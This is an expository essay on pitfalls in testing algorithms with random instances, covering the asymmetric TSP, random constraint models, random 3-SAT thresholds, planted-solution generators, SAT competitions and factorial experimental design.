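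An experimenter who generates instances at random can also have as many as she likes. Gomes and Walsh (2006), in *Randomness and Structure*, recall that researchers in constraint programming, a family of methods for problems such as timetabling, once compared algorithms on only a few instances and may have drawn premature conclusions. Large samples also turn up rare cases, such as the exceptionally hard instances that Gomes and Walsh describe at settings where nearly every instance is easy. These seem to arise when a solver makes a bad choice early and then searches a huge number of dead ends before undoing it. If 999 instances in 1,000 take one second and the other takes 10,000 seconds, the median time is one second and the mean is about 11. A sample of 100 instances will miss the hard kind about nine times in ten.

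An experimenter who generates her instances at random also knows what her sample represents. An average over a library describes only that library, because nobody drew its instances at random from a larger population. An average over 1,000 generated instances estimates the mean for their distribution, and she can calculate the likely error. Sometimes probability theory already gives the answer. The best tour through a million cities placed at random in a unit square has a length of about 712, from the formula C√n with C at about 0.7124, so a program that outputs tours averaging 690 has a bug.

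Johnson warned that random instances lose much of this advantage without evidence that results on them carry over to real ones. He especially criticized papers that concentrate on unstructured random instances, whose parts are drawn independently without imitating any feature of real inputs.

### Easy distances in the asymmetric TSP

Johnson's example was the asymmetric TSP, in which the distance from city i to city j may differ from the distance from j to i, as in a town with one-way streets. Many papers on this problem used distances drawn independently at random from {1, 2, …, N}, where N is the number of cities. Some authors reported that their programs had found optimal tours for random instances with many thousands of cities. According to him, the same programs had great difficulty with TSPLIB instances of 53 cities or fewer.

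A lower bound called the assignment bound explains this. A tour gives every city one successor, and no two cities share a successor. Dropping the requirement that these links form a single loop leaves the assignment problem, which a computer can solve in time proportional to N³. Every tour is also a valid assignment, so the shortest assignment is never longer than the shortest tour.

Suppose that, among four cities, the distances from 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 3 are 1, and all the others are 5. The shortest assignment consists of two separate loops, 1–2–1 and 3–4–3, with a total length of 4. A tour cannot go from 1 to 2 and straight back, so it can use only one of the short links in each pair. It also needs two links of length 5, so the shortest tour has length 12. A solver that relied on the assignment bound would still have to close a gap of 8.

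Now let the distances from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 1 be 1 as well. The bound is still 4, but the tour 1–2–3–4–1 also has length 4, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds this tour.

Drawing distances from {1, …, N} makes the second situation common. Each of a city's N − 1 outgoing distances has a 1/N chance of being 1, so on average the city has about one outgoing link of length 1, one of length 2, and so on. In an instance with 1,000 cities, the 999,000 distances take at most 1,000 different values. Many assignments therefore tie for the lowest cost, and the solver needs only one of them to be a single loop.

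Alan Frieze, Richard Karp and Bruce Reed proved when the best tour is likely to cost exactly as much as the assignment bound, as *Solving a Random Asymmetric TSP Exactly in Quasi-Polynomial Time w.h.p* (Bell and Frieze, 2023) recounts. The probability approaches 1 if the range of distances grows more slowly than N, and 0 if it grows faster. In Johnson's case the range equals N, which falls between the two results.

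*Phase Transitions and Backbones of the Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem* (Zhang, 2011) studied the same question by experiment, with up to 1,500 cities and 10,000 random instances for each setting. The bound usually equalled the optimum until the range passed about N^1.17. For 1,000 cities that is roughly 3,200, so a range of 1,000 is well inside the easy region.

Zhang also criticised the common practice of keeping the range of distances fixed while increasing the number of cities. With distances from 1 to 1,000, only about one city in ten has an outgoing link of length 1 in a 100-city instance, while each city has about ten such links in a 10,000-city instance. A researcher who compares the two sizes is therefore comparing different kinds of instance. Zhang recommended increasing the range along with the number of cities.

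A wide range of distances removes the ties but leaves the bound very close to the optimum. When Zhang made nearly all the distances distinct, the assignment bound was on average 0.47% below the best tour at 200 cities and only 0.03% below it at 3,000. The gap is small because, when the distances are independent, the shortest assignment behaves much like a random permutation, which for 1,000 cities has only about seven loops on average. A solver can merge two loops by exchanging one link from each, and with so many links to choose from, it can usually find an exchange that adds little length.

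Real distances are seldom independent. If the road from one town to another is short, the road back usually is too. The assignment with the smallest total distance then tends to pair neighbours, as in the first four-city example, and a solver has to join hundreds of tiny loops.

Independent distances make the problem easier in a sense that mathematicians can prove. Bell and Frieze gave an algorithm that finds the best tour for almost all such instances, with distances from a continuous distribution, in time

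e^((log n)^(2+o(1))),

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is more than any fixed power of n but much less than exponential time. The calculation of the cheapest assignment singles out 2n − 1 links. Bell and Frieze proved that the best tour almost always uses only about (log n)² links from outside that set, since using more would cost more than the small gap between the assignment bound and the optimum. A computer can therefore search all the remaining candidates. The asymmetric TSP is nevertheless NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. Solving thousands of random cities is thus a real achievement on those instances, but weak evidence that a program can cope with difficult ones.

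### Constraint models that break down as they grow

In the asymmetric TSP, a researcher could have noticed the problem by comparing her results with results on TSPLIB instances. A fault in the standard random models for constraint satisfaction was harder to spot because it often appeared only at instance sizes nobody had tested.

In a constraint-satisfaction problem, a solver must give each variable one of m possible values without using any forbidden combination. In exam timetabling, the variables are exams and the values are time slots. If a student takes two of the exams, a constraint forbids putting those two in the same slot.

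Researchers generated random instances with four similar models, known as A to D. Model B constrains a fixed proportion p₁ of all pairs of variables. For each constrained pair, it forbids a fixed proportion p₂ of the m² possible pairs of values, chosen at random. The other three models replace one or both of these fixed proportions with independent probabilities.

In 1997 Dimitris Achlioptas and colleagues proved that if p₂ is at least 1/m, almost every sufficiently large instance is insoluble for a trivial reason. A random constraint can forbid every pair that contains a particular value of a variable. Researchers call such a value flawed, because the variable cannot take it. If all of a variable's values are flawed, the variable is also called flawed, and the instance has no solution. A solver can discover this by checking only that variable and its neighbours.

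The smallest case has two values per variable, and each constraint forbids two of the four pairs. The generator can choose those two pairs in six ways. One choice rules out the variable's first value, another rules out its second, and the remaining four leave both values usable. A single constraint therefore never removes both values. If the variable is in two constraints, it loses both values when one constraint removes the first and the other removes the second. This can happen in two orders, so the probability is

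2 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/18.

Among 100 such variables, if they are independent, the probability that at least one loses both values is

1 − (17/18)^100 ≈ 99.7%.

With ten variables it is about 44%. Each variable's chance of being flawed stays the same, but one flawed variable makes the whole instance insoluble.

In *Random Constraint Satisfaction*, MacIntyre, Prosser and colleagues reviewed the conference literature from 1994 to 1997 and found 42 papers with experiments on these models. All 42 used at least some settings covered by the theorem, and only 12 also included settings it did not cover. These counts alone don't show that the experiments were flawed, because the theorem concerns what happens as instances grow without limit. They therefore also examined how large an instance must be before flaws appear.

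The longer version of their study, by Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001), also called *Random Constraint Satisfaction*, gives measurements for model B:

| Values per variable | Proportion of pairs forbidden | Constraints per variable | Number of variables | Instances with a flawed variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | One with every other variable | 500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1/2 | One with every other variable | 1,000 | 27% |
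| 10 | 1/2 | One with every other variable | 1,500 | 100% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 19 on average | 4,000 | None in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1/3 | One with every other variable | 20 | 14% |
| 3 | 1/3 | One with every other variable | 60 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 19 on average | 100 | 52% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 19 on average | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Gent and colleagues estimated that instances with ten values and an average of 19 constraints per variable would need more than 10¹⁷ variables before one in 1,000 contained a flawed variable, so experimenters could safely ignore the problem at those settings. Most of the published studies used too few variables and too many values for flawed variables to occur.

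Flawed values did affect some experiments. Gent and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment by Daniel Frost and Rina Dechter with 100 variables, three values and 92 constraints, each forbidding four of the nine pairs of values. In the original model, 49.8% of instances had a solution. After Gent and colleagues changed the generator to prevent flawed values, 99.3% did. Frost and Dechter had chosen this setting because about half the instances were soluble, which is often where instances are hardest, but without the flaws the setting was far from that point.

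Flawed variables alone cannot explain such a large difference. In a sample of 100 instances from the original model, only four contained a flawed variable, but every instance contained flawed values, an average of 26.7 out of 300. When a solver deletes a flawed value, a value of a neighbouring variable may be left with no compatible value and have to be deleted too, and the deletions can spread. Such chains probably caused much of the difference.

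These flaws can also distort a comparison between algorithms. A solver that begins by deleting unusable values will detect many of the insoluble instances almost immediately, while one without that step may search for a long time. The first solver then wins partly because the generator happens to produce flawed instances. On real instances without such flaws, the same step might waste time.

Achlioptas and colleagues proposed a replacement, model E, in which the generator picks forbidden pairs of values from the whole instance at once instead of choosing the constraints first. This avoids the trivial insolubility, but Gent and colleagues found it awkward for experiments. With 20 variables and ten values, about 1,000 forbidden pairs are enough to put a constraint between every two variables, although each constraint forbids only about five of its 100 pairs. Model E can therefore hardly produce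 instances that, like many real problems, have a few strict constraints.

Gent and colleagues kept the older models but changed how the generator fills in each constraint. It first randomly matches each value of one variable with a different value of the other and marks those pairs as allowed, then chooses the forbidden pairs from the rest. Every value has an allowed partner, so no single constraint can rule it out. They proved that this prevents trivial insolubility as instances grow, as long as each constraint forbids fewer than half of the pairs.

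*Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (Gao and Culberson, 2007) showed that large instances from the repaired generator can still contain small insoluble parts that are easy to find. These parts involve several variables, so checking one constraint at a time does not reveal them. Gomes and Walsh report that Gao and Culberson responded with a generator that imposes a stronger consistency condition. Other researchers let the number of values per variable grow with the number of variables.

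*A New General Method to Generate Random Modal Formulae for Testing Decision Procedures* (2011) mentions a related fault in some generators for logical formulas. They sometimes produce clauses with only one usable letter, which can also make an instance trivial. The usual generator for random 3-SAT avoids this by giving every clause exactly three letters.

### Trends that small instances miss

Even with a sound generator and a large sample, a researcher can draw the wrong conclusion if her instances are too small. Johnson made this mistake in an early estimate, based on lists of 200 items, that Best Fit uses 5.6% more bins than the optimum. The item sizes were uniform between 0 and 1, so a list needed roughly 100 bins and Best Fit used five or six extra. The estimate may have been accurate for lists of that length, but Johnson wrongly assumed that the number of extra bins would grow in proportion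 to the length of the list.

Suppose instead that the absolute excess grows as the square root of the list's length. The percentage excess is then 2.8% at 800 items, 1.4% at 3,200 and 0.25% at 100,000. Packing a few lists of 800 and 3,200 items would have revealed the downward trend that Johnson and others later found with 100,000 items, whereas packing another thousand lists of 200 items would only have made the 5.6% figure more precise.

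Johnson noted that rankings can also change with instance size. For many pairs of TSP heuristics, the difference in tour quality at 100 cities is a poor predictor of the difference at 10,000, and it can shift in either direction.

Running times are just as easy to misjudge. If a program takes 1,000n + n² steps, going from 100 cities to 200 increases the count from 110,000 to 240,000, a factor of 2.2, so the program looks almost linear. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies the count by 3.8, close to the factor of four for quadratic growth. Johnson's remedy was to measure each part of the program separately. The quadratic growth of the n² part is then visible at 200 cities, long before that part accounts for most of the total.

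Zhang's threshold of N^1.17 for the asymmetric TSP looks like another case. By the theorem of Frieze, Karp and Reed, the assignment bound almost never equals the optimum on very large instances when the range is N^1.1, because N^1.1 grows faster than N. A threshold of N^1.17 would imply that the two are almost always equal at that range. The experiments could hardly have settled the matter, because N^1.17 is 2.2 times N at 100 cities and only 3.5 times N at 1,500. Over such a narrow span, a power slightly above 1 is difficult to distinguish from a constant multiple of N. Zhang gave the exponent a margin of error of only 0.005, but also wrote that mathematicians still had to determine the exact thresholds. The result remains useful for generating hard instances with about 1,000 cities.

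The importance of small instances depends on the claim. If a company needs to pack 200 items of that kind at a time, the 5.6% figure is relevant and the limit is not. Researchers who write experimental average-case papers usually want to conjecture something about the limit, so the largest instances matter most to them.

### Random cities and the Held–Karp bound

For the ordinary TSP, in which distances are the same in both directions, Johnson continued to rely on random instances. He wrote that cities scattered uniformly over a square "do seem to provide a barometer for performance in practice". He gave no figures for this in the guide, but a plausible reason is that the generator draws the positions of the cities independently, rather than the distances. The 499,500 distances in a 1,000-city instance all follow from 2,000 coordinates. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A must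 be fairly close to C, just as on a circuit board or a road map. A heuristic that searches for improvements among nearby cities can exploit this in both random and real instances.

By that standard, scattered cities are mildly structured random instances, since they imitate the geometry of real cities, although real cities cluster. Anyone can check how well results on scattered cities predict results on other instances by using the online tables from the DIMACS TSP Challenge, which compare any two of the entrants' algorithms on scattered, clustered and TSPLIB instances.

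The comparison needs a standard that works for every instance, even when nobody knows the optimum. Johnson considered several and preferred the Held–Karp bound. The best tour found so far is a poor standard because it changes whenever somebody finds a better tour, and it may be much closer to the optimum on one instance than on another. An estimate of the average optimum works only for random instances, and only if the estimate is accurate and the optimum varies little.

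Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if a tour goes from city i to city j and 0 otherwise. The best tour minimises the sum of all dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ under two sets of conditions. Exactly one link must enter each city and one must leave it. Within any smaller group of k cities, the tour may use at most k − 1 links, since k links would form a separate loop. Dropping the group conditions gives the assignment bound. The Held–Karp bound keeps them but allows the xᵢⱼ to be fractions between 0 and 1. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier to solve, despite the enormous number of groups, because Held and Karp found a way to calculate the bound without listing them all.

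In the first four-city example, the group condition allows at most one link inside {1, 2} and at most one inside {3, 4}. At least two of the four links must therefore have length 5, even if the solver uses fractions of links, so the Held–Karp bound is 2 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 12. The best tour also has length 12, whereas the assignment bound was 4.

On large instances with scattered cities, the bound is about 0.6% below the optimum, so if a heuristic's tours are 2% above the bound, they are about 1.4% above the optimum.

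When Johnson began using the bound around 1990, he could only estimate it, without any guarantee of accuracy. Later checks showed that his estimates were consistently good only for random instances. By 2001 researchers could use a public program, Concorde, to calculate the bound exactly for instances with up to a million cities.

The bound is not always close to the optimum. Charikar, Goemans and Karloff (2006), in *On the Integrality Ratio for the Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem*, constructed asymmetric instances on which the best tour is nearly twice as long as the bound, even though no detour is shorter than the direct route. If a heuristic found the best tour on such an instance, that tour would still appear almost 100% too long when compared with the bound. The gap of 0.6% was measured on scattered cities, and a researcher has to check it again for other kinds of instance.

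Many problems have neither a close bound nor a random model that resembles practice so well. In a 1994 exam timetable from Edinburgh University with 59 exams and 485 clashing pairs, Ian Gent and Toby Walsh found ten exams that all clashed with one another but had only nine time slots, which made the timetable impossible. Gent and colleagues calculated that the probability of finding such a group in a random network of the same size and density was less than 10⁻¹⁴. The group came from the way courses are organised into modules, which a generator that draws clashes independently does not reproduce.

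## Random satisfiability formulas as test data

Early generators of random formulas for testing SAT solvers produced formulas that almost any method could solve. Around 1990, researchers found settings that made random formulas reliably hard. Many of them then began to study the formulas for their own sake, which Johnson considered a diversion.

### Formulas that guessing can solve

In 1979 Allen Goldberg showed that a simple search procedure solves random SAT formulas in polynomial time on average. The result depended on how he generated the formulas, so it does not show that SAT is hard only in contrived cases. In his model, each clause contains a given variable with some fixed probability p, its negation with the same probability, and neither otherwise. Clauses therefore vary in length, and in large formulas nearly all of them are long.

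John Franco and Marvin Paull pointed out in 1983 that a few random guesses solve such formulas. If someone sets every variable at random, each variable satisfies a given clause with probability p, so the clause fails only with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/3, 50 variables and 1,000 clauses, the expected number of failed clauses is

1,000 × (2/3)^50 ≈ 0.0000016.

A single guess at the truth values will almost certainly satisfy one of these formulas, so a fast average time on them is no evidence that the search procedure is good.

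Lowering p creates the opposite problem, by making it easy to prove that a formula has no solution. With 100 variables, 426 clauses and an average of three letters per clause, about 5% of clauses have no letters, and nothing can satisfy an empty clause. If the generator replaces the empty clauses, about 67 of the 426 clauses have a single letter, which fixes the value of a variable. On average, about 11 pairs of these one-letter clauses contradict each other, as A and a do, and a solver needs only one such pair to prove that the formula has no solution.

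Random formulas with mixed clause lengths aren't always trivial, but experimenters have to choose the generator's settings with care. *Randomly generated instances* describes a public set of 50 such formulas, contributed by Hooker, from a model that keeps the density of letters constant. Sixteen are satisfiable, so guessing the same answer for every formula would often be wrong.

Franco and Paull studied formulas in which every clause has the same number of literals. They proved that a simplified search procedure takes exponential time on almost all of these formulas if it has to find every solution.

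### The hardness peak

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, used experiments to look for hard formulas with fixed-length clauses. For each clause, their generator picks three different variables at random and tosses a fair coin for each variable to decide whether to negate it. The experimenter chooses only the number of variables, n, and the number of clauses, m.

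They ran a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, which Hooker later wrote about. It tries each variable as true and then as false, and whenever only one literal (a variable or its negation) can still make a clause true, it sets that literal to true. They drew 500 formulas with 20, 40 or 50 variables at each setting and counted recursive calls, so the results did not depend on the speed of their computer.

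The median number of calls was low when there were few clauses per variable, peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and fell again at higher ratios. This peak was close to the ratio at which half the formulas were satisfiable. A formula with few clauses has many solutions, so the procedure finds one quickly. A formula with very many clauses produces contradictions after a few choices, so the procedure can abandon most branches early. Near the peak there are few solutions or none, and contradictions appear only after a long series of choices.

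These experiments varied the ratio at a fixed number of variables. In many applications, the number of variables grows while the ratio stays about the same. For example, an engineer might use a SAT solver to look for longer and longer sequences of steps that would make a chip fail, which produces formulas with more and more variables. She cannot predict how quickly the work will grow at a ratio of 8 just from knowing that 50-variable formulas are easy at that ratio.

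A median also hides rare, exceptionally hard instances like those in constraint programming, and Gent and Walsh (1994) found them among SAT formulas too. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, ran a larger set of experiments and found no such instances at low ratios, where even the hardest formulas took much less work than the easiest unsatisfiable formulas near the peak. Their solver used a more careful method for choosing variables, which fits the explanation that the rare hard cases come from a solver's bad early choices.

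### The ratio at which solutions disappear

A short calculation gives an upper limit for the ratio at which random formulas stop being satisfiable. Fix one way of setting all n variables. A random clause rules it out only if all three letters come out wrong, which has probability 1/8. The setting therefore survives m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n settings, so the expected number of solutions is

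2^n (7/8)^m.

If m = rn, this equals [2(7/8)^r]^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows whenever 2(7/8)^r is less than 1, or

r > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19.

The probability that a formula has any solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions. With 100 variables and 550 clauses, the expected number is 0.016, so at most 1.6% of such formulas are satisfiable.

Solutions usually disappear well before 5.19 clauses per variable. With 100 variables and 430 clauses, only about half the formulas have a solution, yet the expected number of solutions is about 147,000. A formula with one solution often has many others that differ in a few variables, and a minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average.

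Johnson gave the transition as m ≈ 4.24n. That figure probably goes back to a line that James Crawford and Larry Auton fitted to their data in 1993,

m = 4.24n + 6.21.

The constant term matters for small formulas. On this line, the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable is 4.55 with 20 variables, 4.36 with 50 and 4.25 with 1,000. Crawford and Auton's 1996 paper used a different curve and put the limit for large n at 4.258. Later calculations with methods from statistical physics gave 4.267. By 2009 mathematicians had proved that the threshold for large formulas lies between 3.52 and 4.49.

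An error of 0.03 makes little difference at 50 variables, where it amounts to one or two clauses. At a million variables it amounts to about 27,000 clauses, and the transition is so sharp that nearly every formula at 4.24 is satisfiable. A researcher who used Johnson's figure to generate formulas of that size, expecting half to be unsatisfiable, would get almost no unsatisfiable ones.

### Johnson's fourth pitfall

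Johnson used random 3-SAT, the model with three literals per clause, as his main example of a pitfall in which researchers gradually move from using random instances to evaluate algorithms to using algorithms to investigate random instances. He did not object to studying random formulas as mathematics, and he granted that the threshold raised interesting mathematical questions and that formulas near it were a useful source of difficult, if unrealistic, tests. But he complained that these formulas had ended up "hijacking much of the experimental research" on SAT, though nobody had shown that such experiments predict performance on the much more structured formulas from applications. He considered a similar use of random TSP instances, to estimate the average length of the best tour, more benign because those estimates help researchers judge heuristics.

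Five years earlier, Mitchell and Levesque, in *Some pitfalls for experimenters with random SAT*, had urged experimenters to understand a distribution of formulas before designing an experiment around it. Goldberg's formulas are a good reason to follow that advice. Some study of random formulas is therefore part of testing algorithms properly, and Johnson's complaint applies only when that study replaces the testing.

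In the SAT competitions, the solvers that did well on random formulas were mostly not the ones that did well on practical formulas, which suggests that results on one kind do not carry over reliably to the other. Local-search solvers, which start with a value for every variable and keep changing one at a time to try to satisfy more clauses, did well on satisfiable random formulas. Solvers based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) dominated the main tracks, which used structured formulas. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which of its choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. In a practical formula, a learned clause may express a fact about the circuit or timetable that the solver can use thousands of times. A random formula, whose clauses are drawn independently, has much less of this structure to exploit.

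The ratio of clauses to variables predicts the difficulty of random formulas well, but it is also a poor guide to the difficulty of practical ones. Suppose a hard formula has 300 variables and 1,280 clauses. Adding 700 new variables and 700 easily satisfied clauses that use only those variables lowers the ratio from 4.27 to 1.98, but a solver still has to deal with the original formula. The main track of the 2018 SAT competition included 20 formulas with three literals per clause and a ratio of 3.5 (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, 2019, *SAT Competition 2018*). Random formulas with that ratio are easy, but these 20 were not, because the organisers had removed every submitted formula that MiniSat could solve in ten minutes.

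For many practical formulas, the threshold has no obvious meaning. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the average planning formula in that year's competition, more than 98% of the clauses had only two literals.

### Formulas with hidden solutions

When a local-search solver fails on a formula near the threshold, the experimenter cannot tell whether it missed a solution or there was none. An exact solver could remove the unsatisfiable formulas, but not at the sizes where local search is interesting. Generators therefore often hide a solution in the formula by first choosing a value for every variable, then drawing random clauses and discarding any that those values violate.

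This simple method leaks information about the hidden solution. Of the eight ways to choose capital and small letters for a clause's three variables, the generator discards the one in which all three letters disagree with the hidden values. The other seven contain 21 letters, 12 of which agree with the hidden values, so any letter in the formula has a 4/7 chance, about 57%, of agreeing. At the threshold, a variable appears in about 13 clauses. Setting it to match whichever form of its letter, capital or small, appears more often is right about 70% of the time, and more often at higher ratios.

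In 2005 Haixia Jia, Cristopher Moore and Doug Strain published a generator that removes this clue. It accepts a clause with t agreeing letters with a probability proportional to q^t, where q is less than 1, so clauses that agree strongly with the hidden solution become rarer. The proportion of agreeing letters is then

(q + 2q² + q³) / (3q + 3q² + q³),

which equals one half when q² + q = 1, or q ≈ 0.618. With a smaller q, the more common letter tends to be the wrong one, and a solver that follows it moves away from the hidden solution.

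Even generators designed to hide solutions well can produce poor tests of general ability. *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a very simple solver called PUPPER. It starts by giving the variables random values, then ranks them by how much their values have been changing. It reassigns all the variables in that order, keeping each one's current value unless earlier choices force a different one. After every five rounds it returns to the best assignment found so far. The program has none of the specialised data structures of a modern solver. Si and colleagues ran it on the formulas from the random tracks of the 2017 and 2018 SAT competitions, with one or more copies of the search sharing a single processor thread.

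| Solver | Formulas solved, 2017 | Formulas solved, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 124 | 188 |
| Competition runner-up | 113 | 165 |
| PUPPER, 1 copy | 101 | 157 |
| PUPPER, 4 copies | 118 | 165 |
| PUPPER, 32 copies | 120 | 165 |
| PUPPER, 32 copies, variables in random order | 49 | 119 |
| PUPPER, 32 copies, no returning to the best setting | 101 | 165 |

With four copies, PUPPER would have come second in both years. In 2018 it solved as many formulas as the runner-up and took less time on average, 4.1 seconds against 9.4. With one copy it would have finished behind the runner-up in both years. Si and colleagues tried different numbers of copies on the competition's own formulas, which is a form of tuning, but PUPPER solved at least as many formulas as the runner-up with every number they tried from 4 to 64. They also used different processors from the competition's and limited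 the number of rounds instead of the time, so the ranking is approximate.

Si and colleagues observed that every formula PUPPER solved came from one of three published generators that hide solutions. Heule and colleagues list 258 formulas for the 2018 random track, 60 of which Heule had drawn uniformly at random, without a hidden solution. PUPPER apparently solved none of those 60, so it could come second in a contest for random formulas without solving one from the standard random model. Si and colleagues did not show that PUPPER exploited a clue left by the generators, and the uniform formulas may just have been harder. In either case, the score measured success on a few generators more than success on random formulas in general. They suggested that the competition might need new test sets.

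### What random formulas contributed

The specialised solvers and artificial contests support Johnson's complaint, but research on random formulas also produced useful results. Hooker had argued that published benchmarks favour the methods of the people who first collected them. The research gave experimenters hard formulas that did not depend on which algorithms had succeeded before, because the generator draws every clause independently.

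Random formulas also helped theorists prove limits on some solvers. A proof method called resolution combines two clauses that contain opposite forms of a letter. For example, if ABc and aDE are both satisfied, at least one letter of BcDE must be true. Deriving an empty clause this way proves that the formula has no solution. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, for a fixed, sufficiently high ratio, almost all random formulas require resolution proofs of length exponential in n. When a Davis–Putnam or basic CDCL solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, its search amounts to a resolution proof, so it must take exponential time on these formulas no matter how it chooses its variables.

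*On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes how the measured work rises steeply at the threshold and soon falls to a low level above it. At any fixed ratio above the threshold, however, the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables, though more slowly at higher ratios. Formulas above the threshold look easy partly because the experiments used few variables.

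Physicists who studied the threshold also invented an algorithm, survey propagation, which Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced in 2002. It repeatedly estimates how strongly each clause constrains each of its variables, sets the most constrained variables and starts again on the simpler formula. It solved random formulas with up to a million variables at ratios of about 4.2, where earlier methods struggled. Johnson could have counted this as another example of his pitfall, because the estimates work best when a formula has few short loops of clauses that share variables, which is true of large random formulas but usually not of practical ones.

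Local search had more influence on practical solvers. In the early 1990s Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and others developed a local-search method called WalkSAT, which they tested partly on random formulas near the threshold. In 2020 Selman and Kautz were on a team that entered a combination of WalkSAT and the CDCL solver CryptoMiniSat in the SAT competition. It solved 243 of the main track's 400 structured formulas, while the winner solved 264. Another entry, which combined CryptoMiniSat with a newer local-search program, solved 250. Froleyks and colleagues found that most of the four best solvers' lead over the rest came from satisfiable formulas, and they named built-in local search as one of the techniques that had recently improved results on these. The competition did not include CryptoMiniSat without local search, so it is unclear how many more formulas it solved because of the addition.

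Johnson's word "hijacking" was therefore an exaggeration, at least in the long run. CDCL, the most important advance in practical SAT solving, dates from 1996. During the years when Johnson thought random formulas were taking over, its developers improved it mainly on formulas from hardware design.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem covers only solvers that rely on resolution. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, any algorithm for 3-SAT, whether or not it uses resolution, needs time 2^(cn) on the worst formulas with n variables.

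The algorithms with which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. The exponent in the running time eventually falls below any constant multiple of n, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the big-O constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.32n for 2^1000.

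Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that a stronger version of the hypothesis, about clauses with more letters, was refuted at the same time. The result does not settle whether P equals NP. It also gives no faster algorithm for the TSP, because translating a TSP instance into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. In terms of 3-SAT, it rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are not that fast, so the conjecture may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that if it is, many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold in a slightly weaker form.

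None of this changes which solver to use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that one version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting of the variables on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers every formula that fits in a computer. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and calculated that, at a ratio of 4.26, close to the random threshold, it would beat an exhaustive search only on formulas with at least about 2^10,766 clauses. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad class built on the same plan could beat the best known methods on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicted that no version of the new algorithm would ever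 beat CDCL in practice.

The observed hardness peak also still holds, because it describes how particular solvers performed on formulas of particular sizes. Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem does not depend on the hypothesis, so it is unaffected too.

### The end of the random track

In 2013 random formulas were one of three classes in the SAT Competition, alongside formulas from applications and hard combinatorial puzzles. The random class included both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The organisers then dropped the contest for unsatisfiable random formulas because too few people entered. In 2018 the track for satisfiable random formulas attracted ten solvers, compared with 41 in the main track.

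The 2020 competition had seven tracks but no longer had one for random formulas, and the organisers also excluded random formulas when they selected 100 old instances to add to the main set. SAT Live's *Call for Participation* (2021) lists six tracks for the 2021 competition, including a new one for cryptography but none for random formulas, and the random track did not return in 2022 or 2023.

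## Controlled experiments on purpose-built instances

A researcher who generates random 3-SAT formulas chooses only the number of variables and clauses, and one who downloads a benchmark doesn't choose even those. Hooker wanted experimenters to vary one feature of the instances or the algorithm at a time, hold the rest fixed and see how the results change.

To explain why, he imagined engineers who learned about structures only by entering whole bridges in competitions. Each designer would put everything they knew into a bridge, so there could be only a few contests a year, and general knowledge would be hard to extract from them. Real engineers also test materials in a laboratory, one property at a time.

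### Factors, levels and cells

Hooker recommended a factorial design. Researchers list the factors that might affect performance, such as the number of variables in a formula, the density of its clauses and whether it has a solution. They give each factor a few levels, for instance 100, 200 and 400 variables. Levels need not be numbers, so "type of structure" can also be a factor. The researchers then generate a batch of instances for each combination of levels, called a cell. To find the effect of size, they compare cells that differ only in size. They can also test for an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

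An invented example shows why interactions matter. Two TSP heuristics, A and B, produce tours that exceed the optimum by these average amounts:

| Heuristic | Uniformly scattered cities | Clustered cities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 9% |
| B | 4% | 5% |

Clustering raises A's average by six percentage points and B's by only one, so the interaction is five points. If a proportion p of the testbed is clustered, A's overall average is 3 + 6p and B's is 4 + p. The two are equal at p = 0.2. With 10% clustered instances, A averages 3.6% and B 4.1%, so A wins. With 50%, A averages 6% and B 4.5%, so B wins. Two researchers could therefore publish opposite rankings without either making a mistake, because the overall average depends on the proportion of clustered instances each included. If all four figures are reported, a user whose cities are clustered can see that B is the better choice.

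The computing time for a full factorial design grows quickly with the number of factors and levels. Six factors with four levels each give 4,096 cells. With 50 instances per cell and ten seconds per instance, testing one algorithm takes about 24 days. Two levels per factor would take about nine hours, but the researcher would miss any effect that rises and then falls, like the hardness peak in random 3-SAT.

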